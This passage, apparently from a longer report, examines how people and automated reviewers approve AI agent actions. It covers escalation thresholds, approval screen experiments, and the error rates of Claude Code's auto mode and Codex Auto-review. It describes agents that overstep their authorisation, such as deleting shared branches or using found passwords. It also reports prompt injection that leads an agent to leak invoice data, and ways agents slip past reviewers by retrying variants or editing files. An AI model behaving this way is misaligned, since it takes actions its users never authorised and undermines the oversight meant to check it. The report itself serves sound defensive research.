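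Turan first assumed a perfect reviewer and set a penalty of 1 point for a needless escalation, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that the system should have blocked. The policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything. This is unsurprising because two-thirds of the actions needed a person and the scores did not separate those actions well from the rest.

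Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who catches everything up to a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. The safest policy now escalated only some of the actions:

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if all go to the reviewer |
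|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The simulation shows that extra review can reduce safety if people tire in this way, but not whether they do. The assumed reviewer also starts out far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

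The finding that sending 64% to 72% of actions to review works best does not apply to ordinary use either, because a much smaller proportion of actions would be dangerous. For the refund agent, the safest share to review might be a few per cent.

The order of requests also affects safety. In the simulation, harmless requests reduce safety by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end would not affect the earlier decisions, so escalating more would never increase the number of dangerous actions that run. A coding agent usually needs an answer before it can continue, so its requests arrive in the order they come up, but a refund company can hold the day's doubtful refunds and sort them by risk before the supervisor starts.

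### Sorting mammograms by risk

The best evidence that sorting cases by score can work in practice comes from breast cancer screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

In Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software was calibrated to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. Radiologists were also told to call back women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

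The main results appear in two later papers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, followed the women for cancers that screening had missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
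|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial met its main goal of showing that the AI group did not do unacceptably worse. This evidence is stronger than the simulations because it comes from real patients and working radiologists, with at least two years of follow-up.

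The trial did not test an agent. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial is closer to deciding which refunds need a second approver than to deciding which can run without review. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images with higher scores. Those marks may account for some or all of the extra cancers found, and the trial cannot separate their effect from that of the sorting.

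The score also ranked examinations unusually well. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. The developers had trained and tested the software on more than 200,000 examinations, using biopsy results to confirm the cancers. By comparison, the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested ranked their finished work little better than chance. A company is unlikely to get the same savings from a weak signal.

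When the ranking is good, reviewing only cases above a threshold can find many more problems per review. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 extra readings. About 45% of cancers diagnosed between screenings had a score of 10 at the previous examination, a score given to about a tenth of examinations. If the same share of the cancers found only by a second reader had that score, second readings of only that tenth would find one cancer for about every 500 extra readings.

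Hospitals using the same software can choose different thresholds. Linköping University Hospital uses two readers for examinations that score 8 to 10, about 30% of the total, according to Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*. They estimated that radiologists would do 11,810 fewer readings for every 1,000 women screened from age 40 to 74. This would save €20,703, but the software licence would cost €20,840.

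Their model still predicted an overall saving of €59,320, because they assumed that AI would find more cancers at screening, which reduced treatment costs. Strategies that relied more on AI also saved money in the model, so its results are not a strong reason to prefer Linköping's threshold. A company comparing the cost of review with and without a confidence signal should likewise include the cost of the signal.

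### Where the formula fails

The loss estimate in the formula is often little more than a guess, but a company can test how much it matters by trying a low and a high value. If a bad refund might cost anywhere from $100 to $1,000, the threshold at a 60% detection rate ranges from 3.3% down to 0.33%. Refunds with a 20% chance of error need review at either threshold, and those with a 0.2% chance don't, so a better estimate could change the decision only for the 80 refunds in the middle group.

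This approach doesn't work when the loss could be catastrophic. If an agent could delete a database worth $2 million, the threshold would be about one in 600,000. To show with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate was below that, the company would need about 1.8 million correct deletions in a row. The formula also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $2,000, although only the first could put the company out of business. Such actions belong in the "ask" or "never" group whatever the calculated threshold is. The company should also include harm to customers and third parties in *L*, because otherwise the calculation will leave it out.

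The estimate of *q* can also be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. The refund company could set one threshold for damaged goods and another for missing parcels, based on how often the agent has been wrong about each.

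The company could also use error rates from a calibration table instead of the agent's stated probabilities. But at a threshold of 0.83%, staff would need to check about 360 refunds in a group and find no errors to be 95% confident that the group's error rate was below the threshold.

People may not agree on what counts as an error. Turan had a language model label the 125 coding actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. These reviewers were simulated, but a company's own staff could disagree in the same way. The company should decide which actions it considers bad before it estimates how often they occur.

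The formula also treats each action separately, although errors often share a cause. A forged receipt may convince both the agent and the supervisor, in which case the detection rate is lowest for the refunds where the agent is confidently wrong. An average detection rate measured on easier errors would overstate the value of review.

Review can also be worth more than the formula's estimate when errors share a cause. The 900 low-risk refunds include 1.8 bad ones on an average day, but a faulty software update might make 300 of them bad at once. Checking ten at random costs $20 a day, which is more than the checks are worth under the formula. With a detection rate of 60%, those ten checks would have an 89% chance of catching at least one bad refund on the first day of the fault, and staff could then stop the rest.

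## What the reviewer sees, decides and answers for

A supervisor's detection rate depends on what their screen shows as well as on the length of the queue. Even a careful supervisor may approve a second refund for a customer if the screen doesn't show the first.

### The contents of a review request

Suppose a customer bought a coffee machine and a grinder for $400, returned the grinder on Monday for $190, and now wants their money back for the machine. The agent looks up the machine's list price, misses a discount, and proposes a refund of $240. The harness holds the refund because it is above $200, and sends the supervisor this request:

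| Part | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The customer's message: "The machine leaks and I want my money back." The company's rule: never refund more than the customer paid. |
| Exact action | Pay $240 to the card ending 4417, which paid for the order |
| Combined effect | The customer paid $400 and got $190 back on Monday. This refund would bring the total to $430. |
| Evidence | Links to the order, Monday's refund and the customer's photo of the leak |
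| What is uncertain | The warehouse has not confirmed that the machine came back |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Probably not, once the money has gone. Waiting a day does no harm. |
| If nobody answers | The request goes to a deputy at 4 pm, and the refund stays unpaid |

The reviewer sees the instructions word for word, because an agent that has misread an instruction will probably misstate it in a summary too. The company's rule appears separately from the customer's message, since only the company can authorise the payment.

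The harness supplies the exact action, including the values it will send to the payment system. When an agent uses a command line, the exact command may mean little to the reviewer, so the request also needs to state the command's effect, such as "permanently deletes 214 files in the invoices folder".

As much of the request as possible should come from records the agent cannot write to. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes a participant who asked an agent to add food to an online shopping cart. The agent's log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but only two were in the cart. The agent's explanation can still help a reviewer if the request labels it as the agent's.

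The request should state which evidence is missing. If it listed only what the agent had found, the supervisor might not realise that nobody had checked whether the machine came back.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

The $240 refund would break the company's rule only because of Monday's refund. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorisation failure and illustrate it with invoices.

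A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. A note from one supplier contains instructions planted by an attacker, and the agent follows them by copying individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse. But sending the file would give the auditor data the user wanted to hold back.

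A rule that checks one action at a time would miss this too, because catching it requires following the data from step to step. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built records every file the agent reads or writes and links each new file to everything that went into it. The link from report.csv to the invoice rows remains even if the agent copies the file. Legitimate totals also come from those rows, so the monitor must record what the agent did with the rows too.

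The approval screen can then show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation. It also shows the user's instruction, "summary totals only", and the reviewer compares the two.

### Four approval screens

In an experiment published in November 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested this screen against three others. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups of 20, one for each screen. Each person made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about requests that broke the user's instructions.

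| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

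Most of the improvement came from adding information, which cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Organising the same facts cut them by another 8.3 points, or 7.9 after statistical adjustment. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so organisation alone may have made no difference. It seemed to save about five seconds per decision, but it didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two screens. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain, and a diagram might work better.

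People also refused more legitimate requests as the screens became fuller, so some of the fall in unsafe approvals may reflect general caution. These wrongful refusals matter more when bad requests are rare. If 10 in 1,000 requests were bad, the fullest screen would stop about three more of them than the simplest one, but it would also block about 58 more good requests. At the earlier costs of $400 for a bad refund and $60 for a wrongful refusal, the fullest screen would save money only if more than about 3% of requests were bad. It would save money on the queue of the riskiest 100 refunds, of which 5.6% were bad.

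A company should measure both rates with its own staff before relying on this calculation. The volunteers saw as many bad requests as good ones, and the fall in legitimate approvals could be due to chance.

The experiment also assumed that the statements about combined effects were correct. In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge another six. A reviewer who has come to rely on these statements may not notice when one is wrong, so each claim needs a link to the events that support it.

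### Clearer displays and false confidence

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington ran into a similar problem when they redesigned the display of an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, from February 2026, reports three studies of the research interface Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, in six attempts, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

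The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so this ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still copy a wrong number in one of them. This may explain why the flowchart did worst.

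For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's full record and compared this new display with the original.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster, but there were so few participants that this could be chance. Their accuracy hardly changed, and they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The green ticks on the checklist may have added to that confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a tick. A refund request should show a tick only beside facts that software has checked against the company's records.

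### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A designer can also change the order in which the reviewer sees information. A supervisor who sees the agent's proposal of $240 first may stay close to that figure, an effect called anchoring. They might do better to work out what the company owes before seeing the proposal.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. They had advice from a simulated AI that identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

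When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice right away identified the correct one 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the three slower designs together and 49% for people who had no AI. The slower designs did about equally well, so the benefit was not specific to having people answer before they saw the advice. Accuracy across all the questions was almost the same with immediate advice (56%) as with the slower designs (57%), presumably because people using the slower designs also followed less of the good advice. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

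Later tests gave mixed results. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. Recording a first opinion took no extra time. But the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its findings from the start did slightly better.

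Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge defendants from witness statements. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. After the first group saw the assessment too, only 43% of them gave the right final answer, which was no longer reliably better than the 34% of the other group who were right when they responded to the AI. A second experiment, with 260 people and more cases, found the same pattern.

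Reviewers may gain no advantage from judging a case before they see the AI's opinion when the model is strong and no errors have been planted. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 75% before the AI helped them, 82% when it went second and 85% when it went first. The difference between the last two scores could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three ways of making them stop and think did not reduce an AI's influence on their judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

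Judging first therefore seems a good way to get an independent opinion, but it seems to do little to protect it once the person sees a wrong recommendation. The company should use software to save the first answer and compare it with the agent's. In the coffee machine case, the supervisor would see the order and Monday's refund and enter $210. Because the agent proposed $240, the software would send the case to a second person. Agudo and colleagues similarly suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between a person and an AI, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that recording the first opinion also leaves an audit trail.

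The software should also save the agent's answer before the supervisor's arrives. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse the case independently first, but noticed signs that its analysis followed the physician's answer when the AI could see it.

Working out an answer takes effort, so this method suits requests where a wrong decision could cause large losses and the evidence is enough to reach a decision. A single question may be enough for the others. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to what worked. Asking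 both kinds of question worked no better and may have done harm.

A short delay can also help. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a forced ten-second pause reduced overreliance when it appeared only while people's trust in the AI was high.

### Showing the agent's confidence

Evidence on showing reviewers a confidence score is also mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which a displayed score helped people match their trust to the model. But Buçinca and colleagues found that people whose screen warned them when the AI was unsure did no better than people who saw only its explanation.

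An agent's confidence score may also be far too high, as Kaddour and colleagues found, and a supervisor who sees "95% confident" beside a bad refund has one more reason to approve it. The harness can use the score to choose which requests the supervisor sees, but hide the score itself unless tests on the company's own refunds show that it is calibrated.

The reason for the agent's doubt is usually more useful than a confidence score such as "62% confident", because it gives the supervisor something to check. For example, "The photo does not show the serial number" identifies a missing fact. Explanations help only if people can check them easily. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies of 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking one took less effort than doing the task alone.

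### Answering the request

Some products let a reviewer only allow or deny an action. Wang and colleagues found this in ChatGPT Actions, while LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit the action first. Four of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. The refunds supervisor needs four options:

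- **Approve.** The harness pays $240, once.
- **Edit.** The supervisor changes the amount to $210, and the harness shows the corrected request before paying.
- **Reject.** The supervisor gives a reason, and the harness blocks other refunds for the same order until a person allows them, so that the agent cannot try another route.
- **Ask for more.** The refund waits while the agent or a colleague finds the missing fact, such as whether the machine has come back.

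Reviewers may ask for more information too rarely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit that they did not know, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them admit it more often, but still less often than people without advice. Asking for more information should therefore take no more effort than approving, and managers should not count it as a slow decision.

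An action in the "ask" group should normally not run until someone approves it, even if nobody answers the request. But doing nothing can also cause harm. If the agent asks to stop a parcel on its way to a thief and nobody answers before the van leaves, the parcel goes out just as if the reviewer had refused. For such cases the designer can choose a default that staff can easily reverse, such as holding the parcel for a day. If an approval arrives after the deadline, the harness should create a new request instead of acting on the old one, because the facts may have changed.

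An approval should cover only the action the reviewer saw. If a user approves sending report.csv and the agent then rewrites the file, the agent could send different contents under the same name. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing this with a hash, a short code that software calculates from the contents and that changes if they change. The software stores the hash with the approval, recalculates it just before acting, and blocks the action if the two hashes differ. The same check can protect a refund's amount, card and order number.

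The facts can also change while the request stays the same. A colleague might refund the customer by phone an hour after the supervisor approves the $210 payment. Before paying, the harness should therefore check how much the company still owes and request approval again if the amount has changed. If the payment system does not reply, the harness can retry with the same reference number, so that the system recognises the repeat and does not pay twice.

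### Who should review, and who takes the blame

Reviewers need to understand the subject they are deciding on. This matters more than experience with AI agents, as it did for the programmers who looked for silent defects. The refund company should therefore choose someone who knows its refund rules and common frauds over someone who knows a lot about AI.

Agudo and colleagues add that reviewers need enough time, knowledge of the system's error rate, and the ability and incentive to disagree with it. The median decision on the fullest of the four approval screens took 33 seconds, so 100 requests would take 55 minutes at that rate. If the company allows the supervisor 20 minutes, it has in effect decided that the supervisor will not read most of the evidence.

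Authority to refuse also depends on how much trouble a refusal causes. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a program that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend, a figure the program does not show them. An official who changes a rating needs a second person to confirm the change. Many of the ratings that officials accept may be right, but the extra step makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. A company could instead require a second opinion on a random share of both approvals and refusals.

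Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving an agent's work. A support worker whose bonus depends on customer ratings has a reason to approve doubtful refunds, and a manager with a refund budget has a reason to refuse valid ones.

Agudo and colleagues observe that when a system fails, people tend to get the blame for poor oversight, while algorithms get the credit when it is accurate. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a reviewer in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

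A fair rule would hold reviewers responsible only for mistakes they had the facts, time and authority to stop. Whoever designed the screen should answer for the overpayment if the screen left out Monday's refund, and the supervisor's manager should answer for it if the supervisor had 12 seconds per request. After a serious mistake, the company can show the same request, under the same time limit, to several colleagues who don't know the outcome. If most of them approve it too, disciplining the supervisor will not prevent the next mistake.

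Reviewers should still face some consequences for their decisions, because they need a reason to look carefully. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people with money at stake were more likely to override the AI's advice, and their accuracy improved. A company could reward reviewers for correct decisions, including correct refusals, rather than for the number of requests they clear.

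### The record of the decision

Nobody can apply that rule without knowing what the reviewer saw. A log entry that reads "approved by the supervisor, 2:14 pm" does not show whether Monday's refund was on the screen. Building on the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the refund company could keep:

- the request as it appeared, including the evidence and the version of the screen;
- the reviewer's identity and their authority to make the decision;
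- the decision, the reason for it and any edit;
- the reviewer's first judgement, if they recorded one;
- the version of the company's rules in force at the time;
- when the request arrived and when the reviewer answered it;
- the hash of the approved action, and what the payment system then did.

Staff should be able to add to this record but not alter it. A correction becomes a new entry beside the old one.

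In *Guarded Commits*, the record also works as a permit. A separate piece of software holds the password for the payment system and pays a refund only if a valid record still matches it. The software can reuse an earlier approval for an equivalent case under the same version of the rules, but it must write a new record each time.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing such records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. This shows that the records are feasible, but the researchers did not compare the design with an approval system in live use. The design fails if the agent can get the password. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where they can access the user's credentials, so they could carry out the action without an approval record.

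## Automated reviewers that decide what reaches a person

A coding agent can propose hundreds of commands in a day, too many for a developer to study closely. Some companies therefore put an automated reviewer, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, between the agent and the developer.

### Why agent makers use a second model

OpenAI's reasons come from watching how users of Codex, its coding agent, avoided approval requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some users turned off every restriction, while others wrote rules that allowed far too much. One user had permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with all approvals off. Other users approved commands they did not understand.

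An automated reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and developers can test and improve it separately from the agent. If the agent checked its own actions instead, it might treat an approval request as an obstacle to finishing its task.

Under manual approval, any action that no rule allows goes to the user. An automated reviewer instead lets most of those actions run and sends the rest back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the job. The user hears about a blocked action only if the agent gets stuck or asks. A developer can reasonably delegate their own approvals to an automated reviewer, but not a decision that a company has reserved for someone else, such as the refunds supervisor.

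### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. It is now the default on every plan when people use Claude Code in a terminal or the editor VS Code. According to Anthropic, each action goes through these steps:

1. **Rules.** Claude Code first applies the user's own "allow", "deny" and "ask" rules. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as one that permits every Python command.
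2. **Low-risk actions.** Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, with a few exceptions for sensitive files. Developers can usually see and undo such edits with version control.
3. **Fast filter.** For almost everything else, a separate model gives a one-word answer. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt. If it answers "allow", the action runs.
4. **Slower check.** If the filter answers "block", the model looks at the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.
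5. **After a block.** The agent learns why and tries a safer approach. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions again.

Users cannot change the two limits. Claude Code originally ended the session when it reached a limit and nobody was there to ask. It now blocks the action and lets the agent continue, so an agent that keeps trying has more chances to find a version of the action that the reviewer misses.

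The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. But the reviewer then lacks some relevant facts. If the agent proposes cancelling a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

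Auto mode interprets permission narrowly. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project, and the agent tried to delete the shared copies as well as the local ones. The reviewer should block this because the user may have meant only the local copies. It should also enforce restrictions such as "don't push", but it reads them from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove them, as it removed Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anything that must not happen.

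Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, so users see fewer of the questions that might have shown them their request was vague.

### Auto mode's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates based on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. An action is overeager if the agent is trying to help but exceeds what the user authorised, for example by using a password it found.

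| | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most of the filter's false alarms, but it also lets through some bad actions that the filter had caught. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then over 10,000 actions the slower check would prevent about 810 needless blocks and let about one more bad action run. This is worthwhile if a bad action does less than roughly 800 times as much harm as a needless block. That is probably true of most commands, but not of one that erases a company's main database. Anthropic has since added a rule that the reviewer should never approve sending code or passwords outside the company, even if the user asks.

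The 17% is a rough estimate based on about nine misses out of 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

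Repeated attempts at the same goal can also raise the chance that a bad action gets through. If three variants of the action each had an independent 17% chance, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, and the limit of three blocks in a row exists partly to stop repeated attempts.

In August, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where paid testers stopped 14%. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to write synthetic attacks. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. In a set that Anthropic never saw, about half of the attacks the reviewer had missed no longer worked, which suggests the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared.

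### The comparison of flagged sessions

Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, with serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of its sessions, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. All sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of 7 or more, but Anthropic found a gap at every threshold it tested.

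The comparison was not randomised, because users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Calculating the shares from flagged sessions only can also bias the comparison. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 63 cause serious harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, and the bias could just as easily favour manual approval.

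A fairer test would switch a randomly chosen half of accounts to auto mode and count incidents of serious harm per 10,000 sessions in each half, including incidents the safety system did not flag.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies first on a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in certain folders and run local commands without approval. It has to ask before doing anything else, such as using the network. As of May 2026, Codex sent these requests to the user by default, or to a separate Codex agent for review if the optional Auto-review setting was on.

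Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions based on use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran in the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. The sandbox had already made the other 9,280 unnecessary. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, recommends adjusting the sandbox if too many ordinary actions need review, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them.

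The Codex reviewer reads more than Claude Code's does. It can use tool results and the agent's visible messages, and look up missing facts itself, but it doesn't see the agent's private reasoning. This makes it better informed but also more exposed to misleading text. It interrupts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer can still refuse it.

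In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. The injected actions involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, the denial rate for injected actions fell to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses minor. On a harder set, the reviewer rejected at least one action in 96.1% of runs, but a rejection might come too late if an earlier action had already done the damage.

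The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved by hand. OpenAI rightly treats this as a measure of convenience, because if those users approved requests without reading them, a reviewer that made the same decisions would have repeated their mistakes.

OpenAI acknowledges that the reviewer checks only requests to act outside the sandbox, and that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

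### Independent tests with vague requests

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates when the limits of the user's request are unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in managing software systems, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the extent or the risk open. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went too far.

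Part of the problem was that the reviewer never checks edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the command an agent expected to use was missing, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70% of the bad ones and blocked 32% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues chose unusually ambiguous tasks, so these figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%.

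*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex on the same tasks, along with Qwen Code, a similar agent from the makers of the Qwen models. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The reviewers blocked authorised actions about as often as unauthorised ones, so they showed no reliable ability to tell the two apart.

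The reviewers often had no way of knowing the rule an action broke. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of support tickets. The researchers' answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but this limit isn't in the request. One advantage of asking the user is that a person who knew whose files mattered might have stopped the other deletions.

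Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating which items the agent could change and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Bad actions missed before | Bad actions missed after | Good actions blocked before | Good actions blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

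Neither stronger models nor more information about the items reliably reduced the misses. But more information did help once the request included the rule. In a separate test of nine models, adding the rule cut misses from 58% to 9%, and also showing the models the tool results cut them to 2%. This is evidence that hiding those results, as Anthropic does, makes the reviewer less accurate. Anthropic now lets a company's own software attach trusted facts to a result for the reviewer to read, which could recover some of that accuracy without exposing the reviewer to everything on a web page.

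The reviewer sometimes approved an action even after recognising that the user had not authorised it. In one of two runs, Codex gave 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation but approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible.

The agents also behaved better when the request included the rule, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs. Yang and colleagues wrote the rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete, but real users will forget some. Even so, writing down what an agent may change appears to be one of the easiest ways to reduce mistakes.

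### Judging what a command does

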